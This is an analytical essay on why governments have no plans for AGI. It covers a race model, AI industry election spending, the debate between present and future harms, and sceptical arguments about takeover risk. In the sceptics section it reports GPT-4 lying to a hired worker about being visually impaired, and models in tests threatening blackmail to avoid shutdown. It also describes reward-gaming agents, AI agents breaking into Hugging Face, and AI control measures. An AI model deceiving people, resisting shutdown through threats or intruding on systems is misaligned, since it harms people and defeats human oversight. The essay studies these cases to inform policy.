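Suppose two states are racing to deploy AGI, which is worth 100 to the first to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10. AGI has an 80% chance of working safely and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each state would lose 1,000. The first state to deploy expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the other expects −200, so each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the figures would be −330 and −400, and going first would still be better by 70.

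The incentive to race grows if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its rival's AGI would have only a 70% chance of working safely. Going second then means an expected loss of 300, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The premium increases with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race.

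Going second is so bad in this model because the model assumes the rival is certain to deploy. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −130. A state that expected its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, so in this example mutual restraint is as stable as racing. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which much the same is true when the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of being first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way.

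The distinction is fair, but the conclusion then depends on whether the US and China could still believe in each other's restraint. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 are weak evidence that they might. Tan doesn't think voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, so he proposes changing the payoffs.

One way to shrink the suicide region is to make a developer deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Removing the region entirely would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other way is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it, and two states that trusted each other enough to sign that treaty would probably not be racing.

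Rivalry explains why a government might refuse to slow down its own companies, but not why it would have no plan for mass unemployment or for an AI system that escapes control. A state that expects to race needs those plans at least as much as a state that doesn't.

### Company influence

AI companies and their investors can also persuade informed politicians to do nothing. In the 2026 midterms, though, industry money backed both sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light federal regulation and has money from the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules and has money from Amodei and Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

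Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, but many were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First backed 17, and ten won. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers the competitive races, where money is more likely to matter. By the morning after the election, the side AI and cryptocurrency groups supported had lost nine of the twelve races with a result. These groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

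Campaign spending doesn't reliably win a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

The industry still has considerable influence. A new federal law needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, so opponents need to block it at only one stage. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. A company that can't get a senator elected may still persuade a few to weaken a bill. President Trump also has his own reasons to protect the industry, which he considers important for the stock market and for competition with other countries.

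### What the 2026 elections can show

If ignorance is the main obstacle, governments are likely to do more once they learn about the risk, even when that requires difficult measures. But if the main obstacle is weak incentives, even well-informed politicians are likely to stall until voters reward them for acting, and then to prefer measures that are easy or that hurt a rival.

The record before November 2026 fits the second pattern better. Senators had spent three years hearing from technology leaders, but in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they still had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

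The Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where a few seats were still undecided. The spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, promised to make AI "a top priority". Schumer probably knew little more about AI than he had in October, but he had just seen what voters thought of it. He had also won the power to schedule votes, which he lacked in 2025 and 2026 but had in 2023 and 2024, when the working group was meeting.

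The election is ambiguous evidence of how much voters care about AI. According to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, voters were frustrated mainly by high prices, the war with Iran and corruption. In an exit poll reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. The election also brought more knowledge of AI into Congress, whose new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the California and Colorado AI laws.

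Congress's first moves after the election mostly concerned issues other than AGI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect people from higher energy bills caused by data centres. Members of both parties pushed for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the annual defence bill. Democrats argued over whether AI should have its own committee, and some incoming committee heads in the House lobbied against the idea to protect their own powers. One would expect these moves from politicians who respond to incentives, though politicians who had never heard of AGI might well have done the same.

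A bill that imposed a real burden, such as compulsory testing that could delay a new model, would be a better test. Even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. That would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks 60 votes in the Senate are probably achievable, but that a two-thirds majority for strong rules is not, at current levels of concern.

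Hearings in 2027 could help show whether ignorance or weak incentives better explain Congress's slowness to act. If Congress makes company staff testify under oath about what their models can do, members will learn more about the risk while the veto, the donors and the rivalry with China stay the same. A large rise in Republican support for compulsory testing soon afterwards would suggest that ignorance had been holding them back. If members said publicly that the testimony alarmed them but voted as before, incentives would be the better explanation.

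A serious accident would be harder to interpret, because it would both inform politicians and frighten their voters. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or producing enough votes to override him, will take another shock at least as big as the 2026 hacks in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction won't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything. That prediction would be wrong if the US responded to such a disaster by strictly limiting its own companies without waiting for China.

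## The pull of present-day AI problems

Politicians who want to be re-elected have good reason to work on the AI problems their voters already face, such as fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs. That could leave them little time for AGI. Many critics of AGI warnings, however, argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Both arguments assume that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other, which is only partly true.

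### Why present harms win attention

Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term risks have identifiable victims, create political pressure at home and fit familiar kinds of regulation. Someone who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice can complain to her representative, and a consumer agency may be able to act before the next election. Some of the victims are politicians, when a deepfake shows them saying things they never said. AGI has no victims yet, and no regulator has experience with it.

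If this explanation is right, official documents should concentrate on risks that agencies already know how to handle. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 enacted and proposed US federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model classified which of 24 risks each document mentions and whether it describes detailed measures. The table gives some of the results.

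| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 19% |

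Privacy and fraud appear in many more documents than AI pursuing its own goals, which fits the explanation. But environmental harm and worse jobs, which many people consider present-day problems, appear in just as few documents as AI pursuing its own goals. Unfair discrimination, probably the best-known present harm, appears in fewer documents than dangerous capabilities. How familiar a harm is to regulators seems to matter more than whether it is happening now.

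The counts are rough. MIT, whose researchers built the classification, warns that the language model tended to overstate how much the documents covered. The collection also omits general laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it. Discrimination was already illegal long before chatbots existed, so Congress may have seen less need for new documents about it.

Legislators may spend more time on promoting AI adoption than on either AGI or present harms. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied how 33 national parliaments discuss AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55% involved investing in AI and helping people adopt it, 22% involved regulating or restricting it, and only 2% involved compensating workers.

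### Certain harms and speculative ones

People who want governments to concentrate on present-day AI problems may be making any of these claims:

- Present harms deserve priority because they are certain.
- Talk of AGI draws attention away from them.
- Work on the two competes for the same money and staff.

The claim about certainty doesn't depend on whether talk of AGI has distracted anyone. A minister who rejects that claim could still have too few technical staff to work on both present-day AI problems and AGI.

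*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) divides AI risks into observable ones, such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, and speculative ones. It argues that the observable risks need immediate governance, while the speculative ones divert attention to "science fiction".

If two harms are equally large, it makes sense to start with the one that is definitely happening, and officials can then see whether their remedy works. But people can be certain that a harm exists and still be very unsure how large it is. The paper lists labour displacement as documented and immediate, with more than 300 million jobs at risk. That figure is a forecast of what AI might do to those jobs, not a count of people who have lost them. Whether a small harm today matters more than a possible disaster later depends on the expected harm of each, not just on how certain it is.

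### AI safety as a luxury

The argument is broader in poorer countries, where some people say governments should meet basic needs first and treat AI safety as a luxury. Iluobe and Selvan quote the businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people there lack electricity. They think this view has some merit but make two replies.

One argument for focusing on present-day AI problems is that the most important AI risks for African countries aren't distant. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. Dependence on foreign technology is also growing and will be hard to reverse.

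This works well for disinformation but less well for AGI, because a supporter of the luxury argument could add honest elections to the list of basic needs and still leave AGI for later. Dependence is what matters for AGI, because a government that gives up control of its data and infrastructure today will have fewer choices if AGI arrives from abroad.

The other reply is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity isn't fixed. Large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize, and optimistic talk about AI makes caution look like an obstacle to growth. This may explain why officials neglect safety, but their budgets would be no larger if they paid more attention to it. A better reply for AGI would be that much of what a small state needs is cheap. For example, sending an official to international meetings on AI safety would take little money away from building clinics.

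*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should count as the most important risk, and quotes a criticism that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The complaint about who sets the agenda is fair, but an AGI disaster would probably also harm the countries that had no say.

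### AlgorithmWatch and the charge that companies benefit

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, takes long-term risks from AI seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out its reasons, objecting that many people start with the possibility of AGI and end up treating it as a fixed fact. They then discuss only how to make AGI safe, and citizens lose the chance to decide whether anyone should build it. This is true of some AGI advocates, but Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence, clearly think that building it is a choice.

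The group's own work includes methods for assessing how AI affects people's fundamental rights and tests of language models during elections, neither of which requires believing or disbelieving in AGI. In German regional elections, for example, the group found that safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies. They reason that companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and that profits won't matter if it doesn't. Funding safety research also lets companies look responsible without answering for the harm they do now. The forum post *AGI Hype* adds that companies gain most if governments write rules for AGI and AGI never comes, because the products they actually sell then face few restrictions. Its author admits that nobody can prove what executives intend.

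The incentive is real, but the companies' behaviour only partly fits it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played risks down. Frightening the public is a dangerous strategy for a company that wants less regulation. Some executives have also argued against the focus on catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

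Rules aimed at catastrophe can also cost companies money in the near term, so talk of catastrophe seems to benefit them mainly when it leads to promises instead of laws. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. The voluntary White House Accord fits AlgorithmWatch's argument better, since signing it let companies look responsible without binding them.

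*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. It counts Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped to move that risk to the centre of US policymaking. This claim is hard to reconcile with his funding of Leading the Future.

Loi and colleagues give a better example of influence. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is stronger evidence of access than of results, since the Senate still had no consensus on AI safety legislation by September 2026.

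### Testing whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the US. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the US. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

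Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

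Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The next table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Significant after correcting for the number of tests? |
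|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third study. People in that study also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. A few frightening headlines don't seem to make people stop caring about bias or misinformation.

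The paper's title still slightly overstates the result. The fall of 0.42 points came very close to the usual threshold for significance, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a handful of headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage. As in an opinion poll, people could call both problems serious without choosing between them. Newspaper editors do have to choose, so a front page about extinction may replace one about bias, and an experiment that gives people the headlines can't detect that.

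### What legislators spend their time on

Legislatures have limited time, so members can't spend an hour debating extinction and also spend it on fraud. Bareis and colleagues give examples of existential risk reaching official agendas. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later the Commission made Yoshua Bengio chair of a working group on its code for general-purpose AI. Bareis and colleagues also cite critics who think that SB 1047 steered the American debate away from immediate problems.

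These examples show that officials took up the subject, but not that they dropped another. Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that officials had dropped other AI problems and found few. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it still received funding.

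One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper's evidence is mostly a set of examples, and a critic could choose others, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues' only reply is that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems.

Chueri and Törnberg's count of speeches is more systematic. They collected about 1.5 million speeches by legislators from January 2023 to April 2026. Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and the share of these that were about work rose from 18% to 34%. These figures imply that speeches on AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches. Speeches on other AI topics also rose, from about 0.87% to 1.13%, so legislators gave more attention to AI and work without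 giving less to other AI topics.

That is evidence against a fixed supply of attention for AI, in either direction. It doesn't directly test the distraction claim, because Chueri and Törnberg didn't count speeches about existential risk. The extra time must also have come from somewhere, perhaps from subjects unrelated to AI.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes how the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. In the same inquiry, the Lords committee said that catastrophic risks were less likely but that nobody could rule them out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

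### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix up

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They accept that the labels can be useful, but think they hide four separate questions: when a harm will happen, how certain it is, how severe it would be, and how capable an AI system would need to be to cause it. In a 2019 commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had similarly called the division into two camps a mistake because it obscures the connections between them.

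Many AI harms don't fit the usual assumption that near-term harms are certain, modest and caused by simple systems, while long-term ones are speculative, enormous and caused by AGI. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid could happen next year and be very severe, but nobody knows whether it will. A slow loss of privacy may be almost certain, need no new technology and last for decades. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises the paper and lists race relations among long-term impacts, although bias in today's systems is a standard example of a near-term problem.

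Experts consider some present-day AI problems severe, not just the futuristic risks. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey that defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Even assuming better safeguards, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for inequality and unemployment and for environmental harm, as well as for dangerous capabilities. These estimates don't mean the risks are equally bad, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction.

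Present harms can also make later disasters more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI well short of AGI could increase existential risk from other sources. Loi and colleagues describe one route, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a larger threat. They think researchers pay too little attention to such routes because long causal chains are hard to model, but accept that this needs more empirical research.

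The philosopher Huw Price sees limited resources as a reason to combine work on present-day AI problems with work on AGI risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he warns that separate specialists may work inefficiently. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but they think cooperation fails in practice when one side's calculations make extinction outweigh every present harm. This is a good objection to people who calculate that way, but a government can pay for both kinds of work without accepting those calculations.

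### Incident reporting and data cleaning

Incident reporting, for example, can help with both present-day AI problems and the risks of AGI. Suppose a law required companies that build or use AI to tell a government office about serious failures. A bank might report that its chatbot had leaked customers' data, and an employer that its hiring software had rejected qualified women. A laboratory might report that an agent had broken into another company's computers during a test. The office could use the same legal powers, database and investigators for all three.

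The first two reports would help people now, and officials would learn from the third that developers were losing control of their systems. Investigators would also learn how to get records out of companies quickly, a skill they would need in an AGI emergency. But the law would serve both purposes only if legislators wrote it with both in mind. A reporting duty that covered only products on sale would miss dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory, and one that covered only very expensive incidents would miss most discrimination. The office would also need a way to pick out, from thousands of small complaints, the few that pointed to something worse.

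Work on current harms can compete with work on existential risk, as it does over cleaning training data. Swoboda and colleagues explain that a developer worried about current harms might remove biased and toxic material from the data, while some accounts of existential risk imply that this would be ineffective. A model that never used a slur could still deceive the people testing it, and filtering the data takes up time that engineers could spend on tests for deception.

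Public agencies face the same choice with staff. Suppose a testing body has ten specialists, and each can audit four hiring systems a year. If it moves five specialists to frontier models, it does 20 fewer hiring audits a year. It could recruit more people, but few have the skills and AI companies want them too, so the shortfall would last a year or two.

Competition for money is harder to establish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of existential risk from AI, cites more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received, and argues that such concern needs an equally strong argument. Loi and colleagues complain that long-term research takes up much of the funding for alignment, so problems such as chatbots manipulating users' emotions can be neglected. This is a trade-off within a fixed grant programme. But private donors might not have given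 the same money to research on bias or manipulation, and a government that wants to do more about AGI could take the money from its budget for promoting AI.

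## The view that the risk is overestimated

Many officials have heard the warnings about AGI and think they are exaggerated. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but as Brookings notes, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. Disbelief probably explains some of that change. Whether this disbelief justifies having no plan depends on which part of the argument for danger officials reject and whether they are right.

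### The argument for danger

The standard argument is a chain of four claims:

1. AI systems become capable enough to take power from people.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.
3. They gain power as a means to those goals, and keep it.
4. People fail to stop them.

David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines a longer version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with six premises and a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith adds that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers deny that last premise, for example because our artificial successors might be wiser than we are.

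The main argument that machines will take over depends on four claims, so it fails if a sceptic can refute any one of them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments with replies, reject this reasoning because AI is already harmful and would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Both points are true, but they don't support the takeover argument. People could still use AI to build weapons or rig elections even if one of the four claims were false.

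The survey also sorts sceptical arguments by their supposed mistakes, which presupposes that the sceptics are wrong. It still draws a useful distinction between "deniers", who dismiss the dangers of AI altogether, and "sceptics", who accept that there are some but doubt their extent. Most of the writers below are sceptics in this sense.

### General intelligence as a confused idea

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the concept of AGI is a mistake. He argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence*, subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", in the Journal of Cyber Policy in December 2025. He had been making the argument since at least May 2024, when the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* listed three fallacies he finds in predictions of doom: imagining that a machine can have a general intelligence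 like a human's, attributing human desires such as self-preservation to machines, and overestimating the power that comes from being better at calculating.

Others doubt that today's systems are intelligent at all. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) disputes Chen and colleagues' claim that AGI has arrived. He traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does.

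Yoshua Bengio answered arguments of this kind in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He agrees that AI systems don't think the way people do, but considers this a distraction, because the risk depends on what a system can achieve. He also doesn't think a system would have to be conscious to be dangerous. This seems right, because a program that shuts down a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands what a power grid is.

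A weaker form of Mueller's objection remains plausible. Ability may not be a single quantity that rises evenly, so a system could be brilliant at mathematics but unable to run a business, let alone a country. High test scores would then be weak evidence that it could take power from anyone. But Bengio points out that AI doesn't need to match every human skill to become dangerous. If one trained model were as good as the best AI researchers, its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build something much more capable.

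### Machines without goals of their own

Brookings argues that AI models, even superintelligent ones, are tools that act only when people tell them to, and that any purpose the models seem to have comes from their developers.

The same essay explains why this isn't enough. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. In another test, researchers instructed GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, by hiring a human to solve it. Although nobody had instructed the model to lie, it told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision.

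Bengio describes the general problem with giving an AI a goal and a written list of safety rules. If the goal is easy to reach within any reasonable reading of the rules, nothing goes wrong. If it is hard, the system will tend to search for a reading that obeys the letter of the rules but not their spirit, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. Some people might also give an AI a dangerous goal on purpose. Neither problem requires a machine to want things the way a person does.

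Thorstad has a better objection, about the degree of misalignment. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned but would be no cause for worry. The argument for danger needs systems that care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or that value something else so much that it outweighs that concern. He accepts that small failures are common, such as an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see and put a bucket over its head. But many of these examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models have already learned a great deal about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

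This is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it in the middle of a long task. Brookings cites tests in which Anthropic's models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down before they finished their work. Those models could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. Thorstad himself accepts that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. His stronger point is that no known failure comes close to the kind of misalignment that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

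### From having goals to seeking power

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will want the same means to them, such as money, or staying switched on. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve almost any goal.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

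The argument for danger depends on the claim about permanent loss of control, which is harder to believe than the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six. With 99 other outcomes, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 100.

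Turner and colleagues define the power of an agent in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan that starts from s, and R(s) is the reward for s. They subtract R(s) so that power measures only what the agent can still get. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might have. γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the future counts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. They conjecture that the best strategies for an agent that cares about the distant future will tend to involve accumulating resources at everyone else's expense.

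Thorstad raises three objections.

The theorem is about keeping options open, and shutdown matters because it removes them. That bears on whether people could switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. "Power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is equally useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving whales.

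The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the simplified example, if ten dream states replaced the one shutdown state, a dream state would be best in 10 cases out of 13. The same reasoning would then predict that most AIs choose to enter Dreamland. If that prediction is right, developers can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. If it is implausible, because any intelligent agent would see that the ten states are much the same, then counting outcomes is not a good way to predict what an AI would do, with or without Dreamland.

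Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't acquire their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing shaped his values, so it isn't just luck that he has them the right way round. Training also shapes an AI's values, though imperfectly.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that the theorem proves there is a danger, but weaker reasons to think the danger is small. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and extra access and resources often help a system score well in long, difficult tasks. The danger also remains until developers fix it, even if the fix is easy.

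Thorstad and Bengio also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants the argument for danger to be as strong as the concern about it, whereas Bengio says stakes this high require very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about. The strength of argument required should depend on the policy being proposed. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would need a much stronger argument than a contingency plan, which would be worth writing even if Thorstad's objections were probably right.

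### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly challenge the claim that people will fail to stop dangerous systems. They use "normal" to mean that people can govern AI with the kinds of institutions they already have, and that AI isn't like a separate species with a will of its own. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

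A big part of the argument is that AI will change the world slowly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the large effects, good and bad, will take decades because there are many bottlenecks between a more capable model and those effects. Companies have to turn models into useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. On this view AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability brings sudden effects. The view therefore doesn't depend on current models being poor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned people who had adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not have understood it.

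Slow adoption protects well against harms that require adoption, such as mass unemployment, but much less against what happens inside a laboratory. The hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers that Bengio describes could all work for the company that trained them, even if nobody outside it adopted the technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, now concede much of this. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still hold the normal-technology view and reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, engineered diseases and military AI, and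 build defences against each.

They also think an extra dollar would do more good spent on "control" than on alignment. Control means trying to stop a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong, for example by limiting what it can reach on a network. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see an urgent need for research on control, tools that make known methods easy to use, and standards that push companies to use them.

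So two of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe want governments to act quickly. A minister who agrees with them has reason to worry less about extinction and to choose different measures than Bengio might, but not to do nothing.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy doubt that people can rely on learning from small failures before big ones. They compare that approach to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. The comparison is fair if a big failure could come without small ones first, but Kapoor and Narayanan deny that it could. They expect AI to become dangerous gradually enough for people to see trouble coming, which they call the continuity hypothesis.

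### Who gains from the AGI story

Like AlgorithmWatch, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI companies gain from talk of AGI. It said in 2025 that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into data centres and makes the present direction of AI look inevitable. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, has dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. According to one report the institute cites, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

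AI Now extends the argument to warnings of extinction, which it says make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the US must keep such dangerous tools from China. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

AGI could still be dangerous even if all of this is true. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. The argument about company interest therefore doesn't refute any of the four links, but it is a reason to give less weight to executives' claims that outsiders can't check, and more to evidence that doesn't depend on executives. For example, a victim's report of a break-in is much stronger evidence than a chief executive's remark that AGI is two years away, which by itself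 shows very little.

Sceptics have interests too, so motives can't settle which side is right. Bengio says many arguments for speeding up AI come from very rich people and industry lobbies with money at stake. Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors, though it says donations don't influence its authors. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people, including the reply's author, would like it to be true.

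AI Now's claim about effects is easier to test, and at least one recent case counts against it. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a member of Congress responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang also told the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from O'Sullivan's critique. His warning may still have made Meta's work sound impressive to investors.

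### What the Hugging Face intrusion shows

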